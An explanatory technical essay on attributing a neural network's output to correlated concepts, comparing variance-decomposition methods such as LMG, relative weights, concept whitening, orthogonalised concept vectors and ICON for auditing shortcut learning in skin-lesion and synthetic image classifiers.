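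Even at moderate correlations, a stand-in can be misleading about a single case. It can have the opposite sign to the standardised predictor it replaces, although Zuber and Strimmer write that the signs must match. Suppose age and body mass index have a correlation of 0.5, and a patient is 0.2 standard deviations above average in age and 1 standard deviation above average in body mass index. The stand-in for age is then 1.115 × 0.2 − 0.299 × 1 = −0.08, which is below average even though the patient is older than average.

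The stand-ins do have an advantage when the list contains near-duplicates, such as blood pressure measured before and after a meal, an example from *Contribution of Individual Variables to the Regression Sum of Squares* (Shabuz and Garthwaite, 2019). With a slightly different choice of stand-ins, which Garthwaite and colleagues suggested in 2012, duplicating a variable leaves the stand-ins for all the others unchanged. Shabuz and Garthwaite expect Gibson's version to be fairly insensitive to duplication too. In the earlier example of two people labelling the markings, adding the second set of labels lowers the ruler's share from 31% to 27% with squared CAR scores, a smaller drop than with LMG.

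### Relative weights

In 1978, Green, Carroll and DeSarbo proposed dividing each stand-in's credit among all the concepts, since a stand-in may resemble several of them. They made each concept's share proportional to its squared coefficient in a regression of the stand-in on the concepts. Fabbris, Genizi and J. W. Johnson (not the Johnson of 1966) each proposed using squared correlations instead, and the result is now usually called relative weights.

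In the running example, the marking has a correlation of 0.966 with its own stand-in and 0.259 with the ruler's. The squares are 0.933 and 0.067, so the marking gets

0.933 × 4.80 + 0.067 × 2.20 = 4.63,

or 66% of 7, and the ruler gets 34%. These are the same shares as under LMG. Thomas and colleagues proved in 2014 that the two rules always agree for two predictors. For three or more, they usually give similar but not identical results.

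Thomas and colleagues nevertheless called relative weights theoretically flawed and recommended that researchers stop using them. They objected to the step that carries credit from the stand-ins back to the concepts. Johnson had justified this step by regressing the concepts on the stand-ins, which shows how the stand-ins make up each concept. But dividing a stand-in's credit requires knowing how much each concept contributes to the stand-in. Shabuz and Garthwaite prefer to interpret the weights as squared correlations, which are the same in both directions. This removes the mismatch but doesn't explain why squared correlations are the right way to divide the credit.

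Using stand-ins also introduces circularity. The marking's stand-in is a weighted sum of two correlated concepts, so its own variance has a mixed term (1.24 + 0.09 − 0.33 = 1). With two concepts, this does little harm, because the marking explains 93.3% of its stand-in's variance whether it enters the regression first or last. With three or more, the order generally matters, so the auditor again needs a rule for dividing shared variance.

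Grömping replies that Johnson had presented relative weights as an approximation to LMG, whereas Thomas and colleagues seem to assume that he made a naive mistake. Grömping prefers LMG where it is feasible, but considers relative weights the most convincing of the methods based on stand-ins. This is a fair defence of using relative weights to save time, but it means that they have no better justification than LMG. The time saved may not matter much. Shabuz and Garthwaite report that Grömping's software fitted all the models for 12 predictors in 0.28 seconds but could not handle 20. Their simulations suggest that 500 random orders are enough to approximate LMG well, so an auditor with a long list of concepts could estimate LMG directly.

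### Levelling and built-in bias

Chang and Chen (2025), in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, also defend relative weights as an approximation to LMG. They test combinations of stand-ins and rules for assigning the stand-ins' credit back to the original predictors, using thousands of simulated correlation patterns. With three predictors and the relative-weights rule, shares typically differed from LMG by about 2 percentage points for the nearest stand-ins, 8 for Gram–Schmidt, and 20 for principal components. Of the four kinds of stand-ins tested, the nearest stand-ins gave the results closest to LMG under every rule. But the simulations measure error against LMG, so they cannot show whether any of the methods divides credit correctly.

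They also found a weakness in each rule. Relative weights have a "leveling problem". When all the predictors are strongly correlated, every stand-in resembles every predictor about equally, so the shares become too similar. The method of Green, Carroll and DeSarbo has an "a priori bias". It favours some predictors regardless of the response. In one example with ten predictors, one predictor would receive 26% of the credit on average over all possible responses, instead of 10%.

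Chang and Chen (2026) prove that this bias depends on a table of the fraction of each stand-in's credit that goes to each predictor. Each column covers one stand-in and adds up to 1, so no credit is lost. There is no bias if each row, which covers one predictor, also adds up to 1. Their correction rescales the columns and rows in turn until they all add up to 1. In their simulations, the corrected method approximated LMG better than relative weights did when the predictors mostly varied together.

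They also derive exact formulas for the case where every pair of predictors has the same correlation. In this case, each method moves the stand-ins' shares towards an equal split. With three predictors and correlations of 0.9, relative weights keep 39% of each share's distance from one third, and the Green–Carroll–DeSarbo method keeps 68%. A benchmark that uses LMG to divide each stand-in's credit keeps 53%, so by this standard relative weights level the shares too much.

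These formulas make it possible to check what happens when a network's score depends on only one of the three concepts:

| Rule | Used concept | Each unused concept |
|---|---|---|
| Squared CAR scores | 59% | 20% |
| Green–Carroll–DeSarbo | 51% | 25% |
| LMG | 45% | 28% |
| Relative weights | 43% | 28% |

The benchmark would give the used concept 47%, so relative weights are slightly closer to LMG here despite their levelling. The more serious problem for an auditor is that the two unused concepts together get between 41% and 57% of the credit. Correcting the bias makes no difference here, because equal correlations produce no bias. A closer approximation to LMG would not help either, since LMG gives the unused concepts 55%.

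### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, applied the same transformation within a network by replacing a layer that standardises each number in the representation with one that also makes the numbers uncorrelated across the training images (whitening). The new layer then rotates the representation so that images of a chosen concept, such as an airplane or a bed, have high values on one axis. Rotation keeps the whitened numbers uncorrelated, so each concept can have its own axis that is uncorrelated with the others.

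The researchers tested this on four networks that recognise scenes. After one more pass through the training data, accuracy changed by between -0.6 and +0.2 percentage points. The average cosine similarity between the representations of images showing different concepts was 0.05, compared with 0.74 in a standard network. Some of this difference may come from centring the representations on zero, since representations that all lie far from zero in the same direction have high cosine similarity whatever the images show.

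Whitening has the same limitation as stand-ins in statistics. If two concepts are correlated in the training images, two uncorrelated axes cannot both match them perfectly. If the concepts' correlation is 0.95, the average correlation between the axes and their concepts is at most 0.81, the value reached by the nearest uncorrelated variables.

An axis can also fail to represent its concept for other reasons. When Chen and colleagues whitened the second layer of a network, the images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. The "bed" axis responded to warm colours, so an image of a blue bed ranked higher for "airplane" than for "bed". They attribute this to the limited capacity of early layers and consider it a useful finding about how the network builds up concepts. But an auditor who relied on the axis labels would draw the wrong conclusion.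 Whitening also changes the network, so it suits building a model better than auditing a finished one.

### Orthogonalised concept vectors

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, leave the network unchanged and adjust the concept activation vectors (CAVs) instead. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often appear together because both are common in pictures of men, and their CAVs point in similar directions. The researchers started from signal CAVs and adjusted them all together to minimise

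(error of the CAVs) + α × (sum of squared deviations from orthogonality).

The first part keeps each direction close to its concept. The second is zero when all the vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal (perpendicular to one another). The number α sets how much orthogonality counts.

To check that the vectors still represented their concepts, they measured how often an image with the concept lies further along the concept's vector than an image without it. This measure, the AUROC, is 0.5 for a useless vector and 1 for a perfect one. For one network, they tried values of α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. Values between about 10⁻⁴ and 1 made the vectors almost perfectly orthogonal and slightly raised the average AUROC. Much larger values lowered it drastically, as orthogonality outweighed everything else. The effect varied between concepts, with "pale skin" gaining the most and "young" losing the most.

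The researchers then used the vectors to edit faces with an image generator. Moving a face's representation along the original necktie vector added a necktie, but also a moustache and eyeglasses. The orthogonalised vector added the necktie without them.

In another experiment, they put a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and trained a network to recognise blond hair. They also added a white box to half of the photographs with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Suppressing the timestamp along its original CAV made the network only slightly more accurate on images with timestamps, but much less accurate on clean ones. With the orthogonalised CAV, the network did well on both.

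### Orthogonal directions and uncorrelated values

Making two directions orthogonal is different from making the concepts' values uncorrelated. Suppose a layer holds the marking and the ruler as two separate numbers. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but the values along them still have a correlation of 0.5, so the score 2 × marking + ruler has the same variance of 7 and the same mixed term of 2. The uncorrelated stand-ins in this layer have directions (1.115, −0.299) and (−0.299, 1.115), which are 120 degrees apart. Once a layer has been whitened, directions are orthogonal exactly when the values along them are uncorrelated, which is why Chen and colleagues whiten before rotating.

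Orthogonalising can still correct a CAV. In this layer, the signal CAVs for the marking and the ruler point along (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The nearest orthogonal pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the correct directions. If the network ignores rulers, the ruler's apparent effect on the score then falls to zero.

This works because the network happens to store the two concepts in orthogonal directions. Suppose instead that adding one unit of marking moves the representation by (1, 0) and adding one unit of ruler moves it by (0.6, 0.8). If the network's score is 2 × (first number) − 1.5 × (second number), it equals exactly 2 × marking. With vectors of length 1, the signal CAV for the ruler gives a derivative of 0.74. The nearest orthogonal pair gives the ruler the direction (0.32, 0.95) and a derivative of −0.79. Orthogonalising therefore replaces one false positive with another of similar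 size and opposite sign. It would give the same wrong answer even if the auditor started from the correct directions.

A high AUROC is weak evidence that the orthogonalised "necktie" vector still represents neckties, because a vector that detected men would also identify neckties fairly well. The edited faces are better evidence because they show what the vector adds to a picture, but Erogullari and colleagues present them as examples and do not count how often other features change. CelebA also has no label for suit jackets, so the method does not prevent the necktie vector from pointing partly towards them.

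Orthogonality is undesirable for some concepts. CelebA has separate labels for "no beard" and "goatee", and a goatee vector orthogonal to the "no beard" vector would lose part of its meaning. "Young" may have lost accuracy for a similar reason, since CelebA also labels grey hair and receding hairlines, which help to show a person's age. The method can treat selected pairs differently, so an auditor could exempt these concepts, but would have to decide which similarities reflect the concepts' meanings and which come from the photographs.

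Rane and colleagues object that making CAVs orthogonal fixes one symptom and leaves auditors still scoring each concept in isolation. Orthogonalised vectors help add or remove one concept with less effect on others, but they do not determine how much of the score's variance to assign to each concept.

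## Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Rane and colleagues propose scoring all the concepts together. Their method, ICON decomposition, divides a layer's total variance among the concepts on the auditor's list and measures how much variance those concepts leave unexplained. Like relative weights, ICON uses uncorrelated stand-ins for the concepts, but it chooses them to match both the concepts and the network's layer.

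The list of concepts also includes the true diagnosis, called the outcome. It stands in for the genuine signs of disease that the network may have learned, because nobody has labelled those signs individually. A shortcut that merely tends to accompany the disease should then lose its credit to the outcome.

### How ICON works

The auditor puts the concepts and the outcome in one table, C, and the layer's numbers in another, H, with one row per image in both, and standardises every column. The calculation has four steps:

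1. Find a weighted sum of the concepts, c = Cv, and a weighted sum of the layer's numbers, h = Hu, that have the largest possible covariance with each other. The squared weights in v add up to 1, and so do those in u.
2. Subtract from each table whatever its own weighted sum predicts, and look for another pair in what is left. Stop when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
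3. For each pair, rank the concepts by their squared weights in v. Enter them in that order in a regression that predicts h, and credit each concept with the variance it adds.
4. Scale the credits by how much of the layer's variance goes with h, and add them up over all the pairs.

The first two steps are a standard method called partial least squares. The result for concept k is

share of concept k = Σᵢ ‖γᵢ‖² × ΔSSᵢₖ / Var(H).

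Here ΔSSᵢₖ is the variance of hᵢ that concept k adds when it enters the regression. The list γᵢ holds the coefficients for predicting each number in the layer from hᵢ, and ‖γᵢ‖² is the sum of their squares. Var(H) is the total variance of the layer. Whatever remains is the unexplained share:

unexplained share = 1 − (sum of the shares of all concepts and the outcome).

The subtraction in the second step makes the h's uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add without a mixed term. But the concepts that predict each h are still correlated, so the mixed term reappears within every pair. ICON then uses sequential allocation, in an order determined by the weights.

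When the layer is the score itself, it contains only one number, so there is only one pair, and each concept's weight is proportional to its correlation with the score. ICON therefore enters the concepts in order of the importance each has alone, greatest first. In the classifier with score = 2 × marking + 1 × ruler and a correlation of 0.5, the marking enters first and gets 89%, and the ruler gets 11%.

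If the score is 2 × marking, the ruler again enters second and gets nothing. With only two concepts, an unused concept always enters after a used one. If the coefficients are a and b, the concepts' squared covariances with the score differ by (a² − b²)(1 − ρ²), so the concept with the larger coefficient in absolute value enters first.

In ICON, only the share of the last concept to enter is conditional on all the other concepts and the outcome, though Rane and colleagues describe all the shares this way. The first concept to enter is credited with all the importance it has on its own.

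### The ToyBrains simulation

To test the method against a known answer, Rane and colleagues used ToyBrains, a program that draws small pictures of coloured shapes. Sixteen attributes control the position, colour and intensity of the shapes. One of them represents a genuine sign of disease and has no label, so a method can detect it only through the outcome. The other fifteen each depend on a different labelled concept, from a pool of 100:

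| Concepts | Number | Effect on the image | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounders, which act as shortcuts | 2 | yes | yes |
| Visible but irrelevant | 13 | yes | no |
| Related to the outcome only | 3 | no | yes |
| Correlated with one of the first 15 (0.2, 0.4 or 0.6) | 60 | no | no |
| Unrelated to everything | 22 | no | no |

The researchers created six scenarios by varying how strongly the disease sign and the two confounders affected the outcome. In each scenario they trained 15 networks, using five layer widths and three random starting points for each width, which made 90 networks in total. They trained each network on 5,000 images, and the networks' balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 75.8% on average. They then gave each method 500 images and 30 of the 100 concepts.

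A concept's true share was the fraction of a layer's variance that results from setting that concept to each of its values while everything else varies as usual. This share is exactly zero for the 85 concepts that have no effect on the image. A method's error was half the sum of the absolute differences between its shares and the true ones, after rescaling both to add up to 1. An error of 0.34 means that 34% of the credit went to the wrong concepts.

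| Layer | ICON | Best of the seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 (importance alone) |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 (importance last) |
| Score | 0.15 | 0.14 (importance last) |

The seven other methods included LMG, probes and both kinds of CAV. Rane and colleagues note that probe and CAV scores are not shares of variance, so some of the scores' error comes from the difference in scale.

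ICON was particularly good at not crediting unused concepts for their correlation with used ones. As the correlation between an unused concept and a used one rose from 0 to 0.6, the unused concept's importance grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with probes and 8 to 16 with importance alone, but by a factor of at most 1.2 with ICON. ICON was also more accurate when there were many concepts. With all 100, its error in the last hidden layer stayed at about 0.20, while the other methods' errors reached 0.40 to 0.85.

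Some of this advantage comes from estimating better with few images, not from dividing shared variance better. Importance last does not give an unused concept credit for being correlated with a used one, yet it gave unused concepts three to seven times as much importance as ICON did, even when they were correlated with no other concept. This is probably because, in 500 images, every concept correlates slightly by chance with some of a layer's hundreds or thousands of numbers. ICON discards most of these weak correlations when it stops looking for pairs. With about 5,000 images, importance last reached the same error as ICON in the last hidden layer. At the score, which is only one number, importance last was already slightly better with 500 images.

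The simulation also leaves out the hardest case, where a method must divide credit between two correlated concepts that the network uses. This is what makes the running example difficult. The 15 concepts that affect the images are independent of one another and of the disease sign, so every correlation between labelled concepts that could mislead a method involves at least one unused concept. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method rejects unused concepts.

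The benchmark also couldn't easily include that case, because its definition of the true share doesn't divide the mixed term. Suppose that a clinic's habits cause the correlation between markings and rulers, so that changing one does not change the other. Setting the marking to each of its values then accounts for 4 of the variance of 7, setting the ruler accounts for 1, and the mixed term of 2 belongs to neither. The benchmark rescales the two amounts to add up to 100%, which gives the marking 80% and the ruler 20%. By this standard, ICON's 89% and 11% have an error of 0.09, LMG's error is 0.14, and PMVD is exactly right. But rescaling is also a rule for dividing the mixed term, so the comparison would only show which methods match that rule.

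### Inserted artefacts in skin photographs

The second test used 24,536 skin photographs from a public collection. Rane and colleagues removed the photographs that already showed the edge of a microscope lens, then inserted an artificial lens artefact into some of the melanoma images. They trained ten networks, each with the artefact in a different percentage of the melanomas, from 0% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points. The auditing dataset had 2,459 images.

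The researchers separately measured how much each network relied on the artefact by comparing its balanced accuracy on clean images and on images with the artefact inserted at the training rate. The difference rose from 0.2 percentage points for the network trained at 10% to 7.0 for the one trained at 90%. ICON's share for the artefact also rose, from about 0% for the clean network to 43%. The two measures rise together, which is good evidence that ICON detects this shortcut. The test can't show that 43% is the right size, because a 7-point difference in accuracy doesn't correspond to any particular share of variance.

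The researchers then looked for false positives. They audited the clean network on images in which the correlation between the artefact and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the artefact less than 1% in the last two layers every time, while a probe gave it up to 12%. For the network trained at 40%, they added a timestamp, which no network had seen in training, to some of the images with the lens artefact, with correlations between the two artefacts ranging from 0.32 to 0.95. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%. Signal CAVs gave it about 9%, and the score from ordinary CAVs ranged from 0.5% to 11% depending on the auditing dataset.

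Rane and colleagues take zero as the right answer in these two tests because the networks could not have learned to use an artefact that was absent from their training data. A network can still react to unfamiliar features, however, so a dark ring around a lesion might change its score. Comparing scores for the same photographs with and without the artefact would show whether it does. This would also be a stricter test of ICON, since at a correlation of 0.94 ICON would attribute most of any small effect of the artefact to the diagnosis.

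Here too, the network presumably does not use the correlated artefact. The results would look different if it used both. If a network gave equal weight to two concepts with a correlation of 0.9, whichever had the slightly larger squared weight in the sample would get 95% of the score's variance. An auditor would probably conclude that the network did not use the other, which would get 5%.

### A convention for screening

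ICON's third step is a form of sequential allocation, and Grömping calls that method's dependence on order "completely unreasonable". Rane and colleagues cite Grömping's review when they introduce their own rule. They defend the rule as "an explicit allocation convention" that suits screening because it reduces false positives.

This reply answers part of the objection. Grömping is concerned that the result depends on the order in which an analyst lists the predictors. ICON takes its order from the data, so two auditors who list the same concepts in different orders get the same shares, unless two weights are exactly equal. But as with any rule that enters the strongest predictor first, a tiny change in the weights can swap two concepts' places.

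Whether the convention suits screening depends on whether false positives or missed shortcuts are worse. Rane and colleagues recommend using ICON to nominate concepts for auditors to examine with more targeted tests. A false positive then leads to one unnecessary test, while a shortcut that gets a share close to zero may never be tested. Their rule reduces false positives by concentrating the credit on few concepts, but this makes missed shortcuts more likely when several correlated concepts matter.

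The weights that set the order can also be unreliable. In *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) simulated data with known relations between two sets of variables, as in studies that relate brain scans to behaviour. Such studies typically have about five people per variable, counting both sets. With so few, the estimated weights were often far from the true ones. The weights from partial least squares could be similar across samples and still be wrong, because they were biased towards the first principal component, the direction in which the variables within a set vary most.

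ICON had less than one image per variable in the second-to-last hidden layer of the ToyBrains networks, yet its error stopped falling at about 250 images. The relations between a trained network and the concepts it responds to are probably much stronger than those between brains and behaviour, and Helmer and colleagues found that strong relations can be estimated from less data. Their result still calls for caution in real audits, where nobody knows the true shares, because getting the same order of concepts in several samples is not good evidence that the order is right.

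Among correlated concepts, the lean towards the first principal component also favours those that correlate with many others, because that component gives them the largest weights. Partial least squares has a similar bias even with unlimited data. *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders* explains that this method emphasises what several variables contribute collectively, whereas canonical correlation analysis, a related method that maximises correlation instead of covariance, emphasises what each variable contributes uniquely. A concept that overlaps with several concepts the network uses can therefore rank above all of them.

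### An unused concept that gets 98%

An invented example, which is not among the published tests, shows how far this can go. Suppose that

score = c₁ + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are standardised and uncorrelated. A third concept, c₃, has a correlation of 0.7 with each of them, and the network does not use it. There is no doubt about the right answer among the used concepts, since c₁ and c₂ each contribute 1 to a variance of 2 and there is no mixed term between them.

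The covariance of c₃ with the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, and the score's standard deviation is √2, so their correlation is 1.4/√2 = 0.99. For c₁ and c₂, the correlation is 1/√2 = 0.71. ICON enters c₃ first and credits it with 0.99², or 98%, of the variance. The remaining 2% goes to c₁ and c₂. Because their weights are equal, an arbitrary rule must decide which enters next. The concept that enters second gets 0.04%, and the one that enters last gets 1.96%.

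LMG gives c₃ 49% and the other two about 26% each. PMVD gives c₃ nothing and splits the credit equally between the two concepts the network uses. An ordinary regression on all three concepts would recover the coefficients 1, 1 and 0 exactly, so the auditing dataset contains the information needed to reject c₃. ICON does not use that information to choose the order.

The result also changes abruptly with the correlation. The unused concept enters first as soon as its correlation with each of the others exceeds 0.5:

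| Correlation of c₃ with c₁ and with c₂ | ICON share of c₃ | LMG share of c₃ | PMVD share of c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| 0.51 | 52% | 23% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 98% | 49% | 0% |

None of the published tests would have revealed this. In the simulation, each bystander correlates with only one used concept, so it can hardly be more strongly related to the score than that concept is. In the example, c₃ is more strongly related to the score than either of two used concepts because it combines information about both.

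An auditor could notice the problem from the squared weights, which Rane and colleagues say reveal groups of entangled concepts. At a correlation of 0.7, the squared weights are 49% for c₃ and 25% each for c₁ and c₂, so the shares of 98%, 2% and almost nothing greatly exaggerate the differences between the concepts. Reporting these weights beside the shares would take no extra work.

### When the diagnosis takes the credit for shortcuts

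The example matters most if c₃ is the outcome, such as a disease. For instance, c₁ and c₂ could be two shortcuts, a scanner setting and a hospital's choice of patients, that both correlate with the disease in the training data. A network that learned only these shortcuts would use them to predict the outcome as well as it could. The best linear prediction is 0.7 × c₁ + 0.7 × c₂, which is proportional to the score in the example. ICON would attribute 98% of this score to the outcome and 2% to the shortcuts, and the auditor would conclude that the network had learned to recognise the disease.

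At the score, the outcome enters first if its squared correlation with the score is greater than that of any single concept on the list. This is more likely when the network is accurate, because the score then agrees more closely with the outcome, and when the network relies on many shortcuts, because each shortcut is then less correlated with the score. With ten independent shortcuts of equal weight, the outcome enters first if its correlation with each shortcut is above 0.1. If that correlation is 0.2, the outcome gets 40% of the credit.

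When the outcome is entered first, its share is its squared correlation with the score. The 77% that ICON gave to age in the brain-age network therefore measures how well the network's predictions matched people's ages, and gives little information about what the network used in the scans.

ICON gets the answer right when there is a single shortcut. If the score is c₁ alone, nothing can correlate with it more strongly than c₁ does, so the outcome comes second and gets no credit. The microscope test was close to this case: it had one inserted artefact, and the network had otherwise learned from the lesions.

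One scenario in the ToyBrains simulation is closer to the example. The disease sign had no effect on the outcome, so the networks could learn only from the two confounders, and the outcome's true share of the score was about zero. But the confounders were unequal, with true shares of 77% and 21%, and the networks' balanced accuracy was only about 73%. That accuracy implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the network's output and the outcome. The larger confounder's correlation with the score must have been close to 0.9, so it would have correctly entered first. The smaller confounder's correlation was also about 0.5, so the outcome may have entered before it and taken some of its credit.

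The published errors are medians over all six scenarios and do not show whether this happened. In every scenario, one cause had at least 56% of the true importance at the score, so the simulation never combined accurate networks with several shortcuts of similar size.

Leaving the outcome off the list would avoid this mistake but cause another. If a network had learned only genuine signs of disease, a shortcut with a correlation of 0.5 with them would get 25% of the credit. An auditor can run the calculation both ways. In the example, the two shortcuts together get 2% of the variance with the outcome on the list and 100% without it. A range this wide shows that the share depends almost entirely on whether the outcome is listed, so the auditor needs another kind of test.

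### The unexplained share

Unlike the other shares, the unexplained share does not depend on the order of the concepts. At the score it is 1 − R², no matter which rule divides the explained variance. It is also useful, and probes and CAVs do not provide it.

In the skin-cancer networks, the nine artefacts and nine diagnoses left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained in every hidden layer. In the final scores, they left about 55% unexplained in the clean network and 42% in the one trained with the artefact in 40% of melanomas. Lesions vary in size, colour and shape within each diagnosis, and a network has to represent these differences before it can use them to classify a lesion, so the unexplained variance does not mean that the networks relied on hidden shortcuts.

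The percentages for the microscope artefact leave out the unexplained variance because Rane and colleagues rescaled them to compare ICON with methods that have no unexplained share. For the network trained at 40%, the listed variables explained about 58% of the variance of the final scores, so rescaling multiplied every share by about 1.7. In a hidden layer with 80% unexplained, it multiplied them by five. A reader who mistakes a rescaled share for a share of the layer's total variance will greatly overestimate the concept's importance.

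Rane and colleagues recognise that the unexplained share includes the effects of both concepts missing from the list and concepts that the network represents nonlinearly. Nonlinear representation can leave variance unexplained even when the list is complete. Suppose that a network's score is 1 for images that show both a marking and a ruler, and 0 for all others. The two concepts completely determine this score, but in the dataset of 1,000 images with correlation 0.5, a weighted sum of them explains only 73% of its variance. An auditor would see 27% unexplained and might search for a third concept that does not exist.

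A small unexplained share can also be misleading. In the example with score = c₁ + c₂, suppose the auditor has labels for the outcome but never thought of either shortcut. The outcome alone leaves only 2% of the score unexplained, so the list of concepts looks almost complete even though the network uses nothing on it. Including the outcome can give this false reassurance because it can stand in for any number of unlabelled shortcuts.

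### Variance in a layer and influence on the decision

Even an accurate division of a hidden layer's variance would not show what determines the decision. Suppose a layer holds the marking and the ruler as two separate, uncorrelated numbers. Each has half of the layer's variance after standardisation, so ICON gives each 50%. ICON gives the same shares whether the score is 2 × marking + 1 × ruler or 2 × marking alone, because it uses the numbers in the layer but not the weights that later layers apply to them. If nine of the layer's numbers copied the ruler and one held the marking, the ruler would get 90%, even if it had no effect on the score.

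Real networks also represent some properties much more strongly than others that matter just as much. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had to give two separate answers, the value of a single input, which is easy to compute, and whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is hard. The networks learned both perfectly and computed each answer from a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations.

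Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy property nevertheless explained over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one only about 5%. An auditor who treated these figures as measures of importance would conclude that the easy property mattered ten times as much. Standardising each number, as ICON does, would probably not remove the difference, because most numbers in the layer responded to the easy property, and even those that carried information about the hard one usually varied more with the easy one.

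The order of learning explained part of the gap between the two properties' shares. The networks learned the easy property first, and its share kept growing long after they had mastered it, especially while they were improving on the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard property first, the gap shrank but did not disappear. A network can also compute a complicated property from its parts in several ways, so it may spread the property over different intermediate results. The gap closed when the researchers trained on the hard property first and also counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs. An auditor could not do the same without knowing in advance which inputs the property depends on.

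Much of a layer's variance may have no influence on the output. If the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden layer, it changes only when the representation moves along the direction given by those weights. The layer may have thousands of other directions that don't affect the score. In the ToyBrains networks, the 13 visible but irrelevant concepts accounted for 72–84% of the true importance in the second-to-last hidden layer, 32–46% in the last one, and only 1–2% at the score. Even a method that measured the second-to-last layer without error would give most of the credit to concepts that had almost no effect on the decision.

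Rane and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend following each concept's share from layer to layer. The share should fade towards the output if the network merely detects the concept, and persist if the concept drives the prediction. The microscope artefact followed this pattern. Because it was visible in the images, it appeared in the early layers of both the clean network and the network trained on images with the artefact in 40% of melanomas. It disappeared several layers before the output in the clean network but remained up to the final scores in the other.

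This is a sensible way to separate a visible concept from a used one when the concepts are not strongly correlated, but it does not correct a mistaken order. Suppose the last hidden layer holds c₁ and c₂ as separate numbers and the score is their sum, with the unused c₃ again correlated 0.7 with each. ICON gives c₃ 49% of the hidden layer's variance and 98% of the score's. The share of c₃ doubles towards the output, as auditors would expect of a concept that drives the prediction.

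Another approach starts from what each part of the network adds to the output. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition (CODEC)*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues look for recurring patterns in hidden neurons' contributions to the output, instead of patterns of activity that correlate with concepts. In the two-number layer, a simple version would multiply each number by its weight in the score before measuring its variance. The marking's contribution would then have a variance of 4 and the ruler's a variance of 1. If the network ignored the ruler, the ruler's contribution would have a variance of 0. If markings and rulers are correlated, their contributions are too, and the variance of the sum again includes a mixed term of 2.

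## Credit measured by changing a concept

An auditor who can change a concept, for example by laying a ruler next to a lesion or painting one into the photograph, can measure its influence directly instead of inferring it from correlations. If the network's score stays the same, the network doesn't use rulers, even if they often appear alongside something it does use. If the score changes, the size of the change shows how much the ruler adds. Turning that into a share of credit is harder, because the share depends on what else changes with the ruler.

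### What changes along with the concept

Suppose the auditor of the classifier with score = 2 × marking + 1 × ruler edits photographs so that markings and rulers vary independently, each still present in a fifth of the images. The score's variance is then 4 + 1 = 5, as in the earlier dataset without correlation, so the marking gets 80% of the credit and the ruler 20%. But the variance is 7 in the clinic's real photographs, and these shares don't account for the additional 2.

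The shares also depend on how often the auditor inserts each concept. If a ruler appears in half of the edited images rather than a fifth of them, its contribution rises from 1 to 1.56 and its share from 20% to 28%, even though adding a ruler to a photograph raises the score by 2.5 in both cases.

Editing a photograph changes one concept and leaves the other alone, but changing a concept in the clinic may change both. Suppose doctors use a ruler partly because they have marked the skin, so that ruler = 0.5 × marking + unrelated influences. Raising the marking by one unit then raises the ruler by 0.5 on average, and the score rises by 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. This is the marking's total effect. Its direct effect, with the ruler held fixed, is 2. Varying the marking and letting the ruler respond produces a variance of 2.5² = 6.25 in the score.

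| Why the concepts are correlated | Marking: total effect | Marking: variance | Ruler: total effect | Ruler: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something else causes both | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Markings lead to rulers | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Rulers lead to markings | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The variances in the three rows add up to 5, 7.25 and 8, not 7. In the second row, a quarter of the ruler's variance comes from the marking, so the sum counts that part twice. Crediting each concept only with the variation that starts with it gives 6.25 for the marking and 0.75 for the ruler, which add up to 7. In the third row, the same correction gives 3 for the marking and 4 for the ruler. Sequential allocation gives the same amounts when the cause enters first, so it is well justified if the auditor knows which concept causes the other.

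The auditing dataset can't show which of the three causal structures is correct, because all three are compatible with the same 1,000 images. *cc-Shapley* (2026) likewise argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context. An auditor needs the direct effect to learn what the network does with a photograph, while a hospital deciding whether to stop marking skin needs the total effect.

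### What it means for a concept to be absent

Shapley values can also divide a single image's score, and they work for networks that are not weighted sums. A concept's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score over all the orders in which the concepts could become known. Calculating it requires a score for every incomplete set of concepts, but a network can't process a photograph in which the presence of a ruler is unspecified, so the auditor has to fill in the missing concept and average the score over its possible values.

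There are two common ways to fill in the missing values. The interventional version draws them from all images, and the conditional version draws them only from images that match the known concepts. Suppose a network's score is 1 for images that show both a marking and a ruler and 0 for the rest. In the dataset with correlation 0.5, the average score is 0.12. A photograph with a marking but no ruler scores 0. If only the marking is known, the expected score is 0.2 in the interventional version, because 20% of all images show a ruler, and 0.6 in the conditional version, because 60% of marked images show one. Averaged over both orders in which the concepts can become known, the credits for the marking and the missing ruler are +0.04 and −0.16 in the interventional version, and +0.24 and −0.36 in the conditional version. Both pairs add up to −0.12, the photograph's score minus the average, but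 the marking's credit is six times as large in the conditional version.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version. Their example is a function that returns its first input and ignores its second. Both inputs are 0 or 1, and they are always equal. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. The conditional version gives each input half of this difference, while the interventional version gives the second input zero.

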